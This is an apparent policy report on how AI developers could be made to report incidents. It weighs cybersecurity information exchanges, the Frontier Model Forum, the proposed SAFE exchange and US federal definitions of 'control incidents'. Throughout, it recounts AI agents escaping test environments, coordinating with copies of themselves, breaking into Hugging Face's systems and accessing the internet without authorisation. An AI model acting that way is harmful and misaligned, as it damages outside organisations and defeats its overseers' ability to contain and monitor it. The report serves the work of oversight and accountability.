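An alternative is to plant evidence. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever pays for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the verifying body could insert 20 realistic but invented incidents into the logs an auditor examines. If the auditor reported 12 of them, that would suggest it reports about 60% of real incidents, provided those are about as easy to spot. This would test the auditor but not the developer, which could still withhold logs. Evaluators embedded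 in the lab might notice missing records, as might an outside body that received copies of the logs in real time.

Incident reports also lack a fixed deadline. Gujarat's audits were due every February whatever had happened, so the board could tell which plants had sent nothing, but a developer that files no incident report may have had no incidents. If developers had to sign a statement at regular intervals, even with nothing to report, it would be easier to challenge them later over an unreported incident. This would raise D, what a developer loses if caught, but only if auditors had some chance of finding the omission.

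## Cybersecurity: information exchanges and liability protection

A bank that warns other banks about a hacker mostly describes what somebody else did, so one would expect it to be more forthcoming than a firm that must admit it broke the law when it discloses a pollution violation. American industries have run exchanges for such warnings since the late 1990s, and a 2015 law protects firms that share them from lawsuits and antitrust claims. But participation in the government's own exchange fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024, while the law was in force. Legal protection was not enough to sustain sharing there, even though the warnings required firms to admit little wrongdoing.

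### How an exchange works

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects and distributes security warnings for one sector, such as banking or energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* describes ISACs as private nonprofit organisations. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up.

The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999. It had more than 7,000 members by June 2010, according to the working paper *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013). Members chose among five subscription tiers, from Core to Platinum, with different services, such as data feeds and conference calls about new threats. A bank that finds malicious software in an email might send the centre the sender's address and a copy of the file. The centre's analysts compare this with other reports and issue a warning,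 so other members can block the same email.

FS-ISAC marks information white, green, yellow or red. In such schemes, red usually means that only the recipients may use the information, and white means that anyone may. These markings work only if recipients respect them, and a leak can lead contributors to leave an exchange. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a dispute from January 2003, in which a security company accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing the company's findings about software flaws to third parties, and cut its ties with CERT.

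### Warnings and admissions

A bank that shares a hacker's IP address reveals almost nothing about itself. If it explains that the hacker got in because staff had ignored a known flaw for months, it risks losing customers and being sued. Both kinds of information could help other banks, but the second is much closer to what an AI incident register needs.

In the Hugging Face breach, for example, Hugging Face could have described the agents' methods as an outside threat, but the same description from OpenAI would have been an admission about its own models. Even if companies often share information through a cybersecurity exchange, that is therefore weak evidence that AI labs would report their own failures to a similar body.

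Liu and colleagues suspect that financial firms hold back the second kind of information. In January 2009 the card processor Heartland announced a breach much like one that the retailer TJX had reported in 2007. Liu and colleagues say that both companies belonged to FS-ISAC and that Heartland would have been more careful if it had known about TJX's mistakes. The example is only suggestive, since a company may join an exchange only after a breach.

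### Why firms take more than they give

Even harmless information can go unshared, because a member can use what others send without sending anything itself. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled this free-rider problem with two firms. Each firm spends x on security and shares some fraction of what it learns. Its chance of a breach, P, falls with its own spending and with y, which is the other firm's spending multiplied by the fraction that the other firm shares. If a breach would cost it L, the firm chooses x to minimise

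P(x, y)L + x.

One of their examples uses P = 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)). Suppose L is 100. A firm that learns nothing from the other has y = 0, and its best choice is to spend 9. That leaves a 10% chance of a breach, or an expected loss of 10, so its total expected cost is 10 + 9 = 19. The table compares this with the cases where one or both firms share everything.

| | Spending | Chance of a breach | Total expected cost |
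|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares (each firm) | 9.0 | 10% | 19.0 |
| Both share (each firm) | 3.6 | 4.6% | 8.3 |
| Only A shares: firm A | 9.0 | 10% | 19.0 |
| Only A shares: firm B | 2.2 | 3.2% | 5.3 |

Sharing cuts each firm's cost from 19 to 8.3. But B does even better if it takes A's information and sends nothing back. A then has to spend 9 again to protect itself, and B benefits from the extra spending. A gains nothing by continuing to share, so even a small cost of sharing would give it a reason to stop. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose for themselves will share nothing.

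An enforceable agreement to share would help, but only partly. In the example, the two firms' combined cost would be lowest if each spent 4.8, but each spends only 3.6 because it ignores the benefit to the other. An exchange could also save its members money without making them safer. In another of the paper's examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, although its total cost falls.

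Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's losses. With the numbers above, A would pay 100 whenever B suffered a breach and receive a fixed 2.9, which is B's expected loss when both firms share everything and spend the best amount. A would then care about B's breaches as much as its own. But the exchange would have to verify every breach, and firms are reluctant to admit them. Liu and colleagues would instead combine membership with insurance against losses from attacks. This would at least give a firm a reason to reveal a breach, since it could not make an insurance claim without doing so.

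Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic because their model includes customers. If sharing makes an industry's products more secure, customers buy more and firms compete less fiercely on price. One firm's sharing then encourages the other to share, and sharing is worth more to larger firms and in more competitive industries. The leading AI labs might therefore benefit from sharing, provided customers reward the whole industry for it. But a lab might instead win customers when a rival has an incident. Gordon and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model but note that it would be a reason not to help a competitor.

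### What the 2015 Act protects

Weaker price competition is also the kind of result that worries antitrust authorities, and fear of antitrust law has long discouraged rivals from sharing information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed this and several other legal risks. It left sharing voluntary. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act:

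- exempts firms from antitrust liability for exchanging cybersecurity information;
- protects them from liability for monitoring their own systems and for disclosing personal information related to a threat;
- keeps what they share out of reach of freedom of information requests;
- preserves legal privilege and trade secret protection for shared material;
- limits federal agencies to using the material for cybersecurity purposes.

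The protection applies to "cyber threat indicators", such as hackers' methods of getting past security controls, and to defensive measures. It would probably cover a technique that an AI agent used to break into a server, but it is less clear that it would cover an account of why the developer failed to stop the agent.

In the inequality R < qD, the Act lowers the legal part of R, the cost of reporting. It does not stop customers from leaving after a report, and it has little effect on q, the chance that an unreported incident is discovered, or D, what the company loses if it is.

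Some firms also doubt the protection. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) lists barriers that the Justice Department still encountered about a decade after the Act passed. Some companies believed sharing could raise antitrust problems or help competitors, and some thought cooperating with law enforcement could lead to trouble with regulators. The government is allowed to use shared information to prosecute certain offences, but senior prosecutors could not recall ever using it as evidence.

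### The government's exchange after 2020

The Act also led to Automated Indicator Sharing, a free programme that passes threat information between computers in real time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which shares its initials with the Act) has run it since 2016. Participants include federal agencies, companies, state governments and ISACs. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2025).

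| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume mostly reflects the activity of one or two large contributors. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing in 2022, which explains nearly all of that year's fall. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information into the programme. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and added more than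 4 million items to each of two collections. Most participants had little to do with either change, so the total alone gives a misleading picture of sharing across the programme.

The number of participants better indicates how many organisations found the programme worthwhile. The inspector general blames the fall in participation partly on poor outreach. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting the programme without explanation. One major organisation found out about the programme only through its own research.

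But the number of participants had already halved in 2021, before CISA stopped promoting the programme. Poor recruitment also does not readily explain why existing participants left. Low-quality information may be a better explanation. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress on improving quality in 2019 and 2020, just before the fall. The later report by the intelligence community's inspector general describes similar problems. Many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to judge whether they were still relevant, and one Treasury security team received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

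The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views in the latest review, and only 10 replied. Those 10 found the programme useful, but organisations that had left could say more about the decline. Some of them may have moved to other channels. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) claims that cybersecurity sharing as a whole has grown over the past decade but gives no figures.

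The Act protected participants both while the programme grew and while it shrank, so protection alone cannot explain either trend. But without that protection, some firms might never have joined, and more might have left.

### Expiry and renewal

The Act's expiry was a rough test of whether it was necessary. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over government funding, and Congress did not restore it until 12 November. That extension expired on 30 January 2026. On 3 February President Trump signed another, which applied retroactively and lasted until the end of September.

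The first lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on information sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). If so, firms may depend on the protection less than industry groups claim. But the lapse lasted only six weeks, and firms could reasonably expect Congress to bring back a popular law, so a longer lapse might have changed their behaviour. CISA officials had told the inspector general that expiry would probably reduce the amount of information shared.

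Congress has since extended the Act again, to 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). An AI information exchange that relied on the Act would have to persuade labs to share under a protection that keeps coming close to expiry.

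### A reporting duty still waiting for its rule

Congress also created a duty to report when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, after a ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and information technology, will have to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA will be able to issue subpoenas, which the government can enforce in court, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). This should raise D, the loss from being caught staying silent, which the 2015 Act left largely unchanged.

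The duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. If it had applied in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to report the breach, if it was large enough for the rule to cover. OpenAI might have had to report any serious damage to its own systems, but it is less clear that it would have had to report what its models did to another organisation's systems.

The duty takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after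 Congress passed the law.

Much of the delay comes from objections to the proposal's breadth. It would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), and many of them already report to other agencies. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) quotes Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, calling the draft "not good". He had wanted a single reporting duty to replace the many existing ones.

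Under CIRCIA, a report to another federal agency counts if that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. By June, CISA had given few details of its progress on these agreements. A reporting duty for a handful of AI labs would avoid the problem of covering hundreds of thousands of organisations. But a lab whose model broke into a hospital's computers could still owe separate reports to state, federal and European authorities, each with its own deadline.

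## The Frontier Model Forum: an association of AI developers

Six large AI developers already exchange safety warnings through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Since March 2025 they have had a voluntary agreement to tell one another about ways to bypass their models' safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement does not clearly cover a developer losing control of its own model, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it for the incidents of July 2026. The Forum does not publish figures on what its members share.

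### Members, money and governance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director listed the same six members in testimony to a House subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). As of 10 September, the Forum's *Publications* page showed no later news about membership.

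xAI, Nvidia and all the Chinese developers are absent. Capability alone probably doesn't explain this. Under the definition in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a developer can be months behind the leaders and still have one. Nvidia instead leads the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for cyber defence. SpaceX, IBM and Hugging Face have joined it, according to The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026). Hugging Face and OpenAI, the victim and the source of the July breach, therefore belong to different industry groups.

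Members' fees fund the Forum, and an operating board of members' representatives oversees it. The founders promised in 2023 to set up an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, but the Forum's current governance summary does not mention one.

The chemical industry's association mainly offered lobbying, which also benefited firms that did not join. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and its members exchange warnings that other developers do not get, so a developer would be worse off if it lost its membership. But before the others could expel a member for withholding information, they would have to notice that it was doing so. The nuclear industry's association inspects its members, but none of the Forum's three mandates (best practices, safety research and information sharing) involves inspection.

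### What the agreement covers

Members spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections, and signed it 20 months after the Forum's launch. Meanwhile, the Forum tried out briefings on work that members were publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The agreement covers serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The table compares the agreement's three categories with the Hugging Face breach.

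| Category | The Forum's examples | Fit with the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Weak: nobody outside had tampered with the models |
| Threats | Potential attackers and their methods | Weak: the models were the attackers, not the target |
| Capabilities of concern | Weapons development, offensive hacking, model autonomy | Partial: covers what the models could do, but not clearly what they did |

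Under the third category, OpenAI could have usefully warned the other members that a research model could find unknown software flaws and cooperate with copies of itself. But it could have done so without disclosing that the model had broken into another company or that staff had missed the significance of signs in May, both of which an incident register needs to include.

The definition of a vulnerability includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which arguably covers a model's tendency to escape. However, the examples all concern people attacking a model, which suggests a narrower meaning. The distinction matters even though sharing is voluntary, because a member that shared something outside the agreement's categories might lose its legal protections.

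### Handling rules and missing figures

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a policy brief from May, lists nine permitted uses, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. All nine have to serve safety or security. For example, OpenAI could test its own models against a jailbreak that Google found, but could not use it in a sales pitch.

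This only partly reduces the risk that rivals will exploit a report. Managers who learn that a competitor's next model keeps escaping its test environment can't forget this when they plan their own launch, and it would be hard to prove that the knowledge had influenced them.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Its May brief credits the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of items shared or describes a particular improvement.

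Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether all six firms contribute or whether one or two supply most of the information, as happened in the US government's cybersecurity exchange. They also can't tell how quickly members share a problem, or whether any member has ever reported a failure of its own. The total number of items shared would not settle that last question, because a firm risks little by sharing a jailbreak. Outsiders often find jailbreaks, and the same one may work on several developers' models. Even a hundred shared jailbreaks would therefore be weak evidence of how candid members are about embarrassing failures.

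In November the Forum proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, similar to the one that security teams use for software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easily people can deploy it. Anthropic had earlier published a draft scale, which it worked on with partners in its Glasswing cyberdefence project. A common scale could help members decide which jailbreaks to share first. Developers with tens of thousands of incidents to review could use a similar scale for models that misbehave without a jailbreak.

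### The Forum's case for separate tools

The Forum argues in its May brief that policymakers often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant to help everyone learn. Incident reporting follows a particular event, goes one way to an authority and is usually required by law. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, which is mainly the developer's job. The Forum warns that rules that confuse the three will fail. For instance, firms would share less if warning other firms triggered a duty to report the warning to the government.

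This conflict is real because California's 15-day deadline runs from the date of discovery, and a developer that had described an incident to five competitors could hardly claim later that it had not discovered it. Sharing also raises the chance of exposure, since five more firms would know about the incident. A firm that wanted to hide a reportable incident from the state would therefore not tell the Forum about it either. Lawmakers could reassure such a firm by exempting shared information from reporting duties, but then developers could tell their rivals things they kept from the government. The brief recommends only careful drafting, not an exemption. The conflict does not arise for incidents that no law requires anyone to report.

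The Forum's argument about deadlines is weaker. It warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if firms are expected to have found the cause by then. But a first notice can be limited to what the firm knows so far, with the analysis to follow. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' involvement a day after its alarm went off, long before it understood what had happened. The problem is forms that require too much information too early, and lawmakers can fix that without lengthening the deadline.

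The brief cites aviation as a source of lessons, but NASA's reporting system for pilots does not fit neatly into the brief's categories. Pilots report particular events after they happen, as in incident reporting, but they do so voluntarily and mainly so that others can learn, as in information sharing. The brief allows for voluntary reports to authorities but says little about them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), a set of slides the Forum presented at a NIST workshop two days later, states that the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The Forum runs an exchange for general warnings and leaves mandatory reporting to governments, so a developer still has no obvious place to report its own failures voluntarily.

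This gap matters most for near misses. The Forum wants to leave them to voluntary channels, because a broad duty to report them could overwhelm regulators with reports and discourage early warnings. The concern about volume is reasonable, but a voluntary channel has to give firms a reason to report near misses, and the Forum's own channel does not clearly accept reports about a member's loss of control. The companies that fund the Forum would also be subject to any broader duty, so its preference for narrow duties coincides with their interests. That is a reason to want evidence that the voluntary channel works, though it doesn't make the preference wrong.

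### Was the agreement used in July?

On 12 May, the day the Forum published its brief, an OpenAI agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's technical report on the breach. The brief would let developers decide whether to share early signals like this. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some unauthorised internet access. A warning then could have been valuable to Anthropic, whose own models had been getting out of misconfigured tests since April. Anthropic might have started its review two months earlier. But the news did not spread far even within OpenAI, so it was unlikely to reach a competitor.

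After the breach, OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike and with METR and Redwood. It shared what it had learned on its blog and at Black Hat, a security conference, and the Forum's members could learn from both like everyone else. By 10 September the Forum had published nothing about the breach. Its only new brief since OpenAI's disclosure was about AI agents and biological tools.

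Members may still have discussed the breach confidentially, and the public would not know. The little evidence available suggests they did not, since Anthropic began its review in response to the public news. But OpenAI made its announcement a day after connecting its models to the breach, so a private warning about the connection could have reached Anthropic at most a day before the public news.

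Hugging Face could not have used the agreement because it is not a Forum member. *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Satter, 2026) quotes Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue as saying the company had suspected that the attack came from a frontier lab. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's call. If the Forum had taken enquiries from victims, it could have asked all six members to search their logs on the first day, and OpenAI might not have had to wait for an alarm on 19 July. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, told Satter that labs and government evaluators could not yet contain and monitor such escapes and tell those affected.

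The Forum planned in February to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now plan a separate body that would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

### Sharing to stop copycats

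Members have cooperated more visibly against competitors distilling their models without permission. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, and labs do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of unauthorized distillation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

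Three members, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have been using the Forum to help one another detect such attempts, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg story that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year. The labs also object on safety grounds, because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards.

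Labs have a shared interest in reporting distillation that they often lack for incidents. A firm that reports distillation is accusing somebody else and admits little about itself. It also gains by protecting its rivals, since a cheap imitation of Anthropic's Claude would take customers from OpenAI and Google too. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that firms will share nothing, on the assumption that one firm gains nothing from helping another. That assumption fails for distillation. But when a rival's model breaks into somebody's computers, a lab may win customers by saying nothing about any similar incident involving its own.

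Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what firms can share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The firms were reportedly already sharing by then, so legal uncertainty had not stopped them, although it may have limited what they shared. Legal uncertainty is probably a smaller obstacle to sharing incidents than the lack of a commercial reason to do so. There are no public figures on whether the cooperation has reduced copying.

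### The proposed AI-ISAC

The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended an information exchange, the AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would spread warnings about AI security among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, which could be victims of a rogue or misused model but cannot join the Forum. If an AI agent broke into one hospital, the AI-ISAC could quickly warn others about the agent's methods. It would be less likely to find out why the developer had lost control, because the hospital would not know and the developer might not be a member.

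The plan only recommended the centre, and its current status is unclear. Meserole told Congress in June that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones. He mentioned the sector exchanges, the Forum's agreement and developers' voluntary arrangements with the US government. He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster, which is plausible given how long the Forum's members took to agree. A month later, though, none of these channels put Hugging Face in touch with OpenAI before OpenAI's own alarm led to contact.

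A new centre would also have to keep its members. The Department of Homeland Security's automated exchange has lost most of its participants. Hospitals and power companies would have little reason to stay in an AI-ISAC that only repeated the news, so the centre would need information from the developers.

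## The SAFE proposal and the US government's voluntary channel

The Frontier Model Forum leaves developers without an obvious place to report their own failures voluntarily, but two possible recipients emerged in 2026. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group led by Nvidia, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents. In October three US agencies asked developers to share such information with the government voluntarily. SAFE would not protect developers from penalties, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance. The agencies define incidents more broadly than SAFE does, but the government is also threatening developers that report late.

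### What SAFE's members would report

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published its draft SAFE proposal on 4 August 2026 and invited comments. According to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face about three weeks before the draft was published.

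Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would agree to report. They are cases in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. The rule on probing can apply before an agent has broken into anything, so it is much broader than California's threshold. But it depends on what the operator suspects, so a developer that never looks at its logs would not trigger it.

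Under the draft, an event would be reportable even if nobody intended it. Believing an environment was simulated "may explain an incident" but would not remove the duty to report it. This would cover Anthropic's test breaches. The testers had told the models they were in an offline simulation, although the machines were connected to the internet, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

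After an incident, members would have to keep detailed records, including prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and credentials, and any human approvals. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories of evidence and argues that the list will determine which incidents exist, because institutions cannot see an event without these records. This claim seems too strong, since the duty to report depends on what the agent did. But other firms would learn little from an incident if its developer had kept poor logs.

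The draft sets several deadlines. Most of them come from Axios, and the 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive:

- as soon as possible, the member notifies affected organisations;
- within 72 hours, it tells customers about a credible exposure of their data;
- within four business days, it sends SAFE an initial confidential report;
- within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate;
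- within 90 days, it provides an update on its fixes.

In July, OpenAI would have met both the four-day deadline and California's 15-day deadline if each period had started only when its investigators connected their models to Hugging Face.

The 30-day deadline is the easiest to avoid. The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a firm that expects a lawsuit could presumably cite the lawsuit as a legal constraint.

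Neither the Linux Foundation nor Axios describes any penalty for a member that fails to report. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would promote learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement". SAFE could perhaps expel a member that doesn't report, but the firm would lose less from expulsion if SAFE publishes tests, detection rules and other guidance for anyone to use, as it hopes to do.

### Who has joined

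The Alliance launched on 27 July and had more than 120 members about a week later. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) names Adobe, Amazon, Capital One, Microsoft, Uber and Visa among them and describes a safety model that the French developer Mistral contributed. Amazon and Microsoft also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, has also joined the Alliance.

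Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the Alliance. The draft invites AI developers in general to take part, so the two companies might be able to use SAFE without joining, but nothing would require them to use it.

Many of the Alliance's members use AI systems or defend against them but do not develop frontier models. They could still usefully report incidents in which they were victims. If several victims sent SAFE their records, its analysts might recognise that the same agents were involved and ask the likely developers to check their logs. SAFE could also compare victims' reports with what developers disclosed.

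As of early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. There is no public sign that SAFE has started taking reports.

### How SAFE differs from NASA's system

The Linux Foundation and Nvidia cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. The draft resembles ASRS mainly in emphasizing confidentiality and learning from near misses.

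| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Public agency that cannot punish pilots | Body that participating organisations would run |
| Role of government | The aviation regulator pays for the system and offers the waiver | "Non-controlling observers" |
| Reporters | Individuals | Mostly organisations |
| Reward for reporting | Waiver of the penalty for many inadvertent violations | No safe harbour |
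| Time limit | Ten days, to qualify for the waiver | Four business days |
| Reporter's identity | NASA removes it and keeps no copy | Confidential at first, but the member may have to publish its own account |
| Lessons | Public database and newsletter | Public guidance "where appropriate" |

The requirement to publish is a large departure from ASRS, which lets other pilots read about a mistake without learning who made it. A SAFE member following the normal timetable would publish an account of its own failure a month after the event, so confidentiality would delay the commercial damage by a few weeks but not prevent it.

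Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, works like a flight recorder. He wants cybersecurity experts to be able to read its records after an accident. In aviation, accident investigators read flight recorders, while ASRS relies on what pilots choose to write. SAFE would combine the two jobs, so a developer would be giving a supposedly confidential recipient the kind of evidence that investigators use to establish what went wrong.

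SAFE may also do little to help an engineer whose employer prefers not to report an incident. The draft invites independent researchers to take part, but its duties and deadlines are written for organisations.

### Critics and the drafters' answer

In an essay for CircleID, Gabriel Accascina welcomes the proposal but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. He notes that the draft gives no role to any international public institution, and he wants bodies such as the OECD to help define what counts as an incident. He cites the management of internet domain names as a precedent. A process the US government began in 1998 led to a private organisation, ICANN, and the arguments over its international legitimacy were not settled until 2016. He worries that SAFE's categories will similarly become fixed during a pilot that only its founders can shape.

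The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor would control the findings. That would stop Nvidia, for example, from suppressing a report about its own products. It would do less to stop members from pursuing an interest that most of them share, such as keeping the definition of a near miss narrow.

Accascina also fears that lessons will stay with members. He proposes keeping reports confidential but making lessons public by default. Any exception should be narrow and temporary, and the organisation that had the incident should not be the only judge of it. This is the better rule for safety, because a small developer outside the Alliance can have the same faulty test environment as a member. But it removes one of the few rewards SAFE could offer for joining. NASA can share its lessons with everyone and still receive reports, because pilots who report get the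 waiver.

TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* objects mainly to the lack of any such waiver. It credits ASRS's success to NASA's custody of the reports, immunity for reporters and the removal of their names. A reader of Accascina's essay, who thought legislators would be reluctant to grant AI companies immunity, asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina answered that a common record would at least be better than none.

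The reader's example gives that answer some support. According to him, a cloud firewall detected an agent called ROME escaping during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team first took this for an ordinary security incident and traced it to their own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with their training records. They described the episode in a small part of a long research paper, and the media overlooked it for months. The developers were evidently willing to disclose what had happened but had no place to report it where others would reliably look.

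The drafters reply to critics that security teams already share information. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy head of information security, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people "want to share". But his colleagues did not have to give anything up to support a draft in its first week. As with other cybersecurity exchanges, their support is also better evidence that members will share warnings about attackers than that they will admit their own failures. The US government's automated exchange lost most of its participants while a federal law protected them from lawsuits, and SAFE would start without special protection.

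Reports of near misses will probably be the hardest to get. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects these reports to be the most valuable. An agent that probes a boundary and fails leaves no flaw to patch and no breach to announce, so nobody else hears about it unless the member reports it. A member that doesn't report a near miss therefore has little to fear, and SAFE offers no reward for reporting one.

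### What the federal agencies mean by a control incident

In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In federal documents the term therefore covers AI generally and does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people.

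On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. National Law Review gives the practices' two main definitions. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee the agents. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of such an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

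Hoefer points out that an event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies do not treat that as a control incident.

SAFE's list is about breaking into systems and exposing information, so the two definitions cover different events. The table applies both definitions to some cases from 2026 and two invented ones.

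| Event | On SAFE's list? | Federal control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Access to private files on the Medicare portal | Yes | Yes |
| Visa applications through a public form | Doubtful, since anyone can use the form | Probably |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Doubtful, for the same reason | Probably; the agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders |
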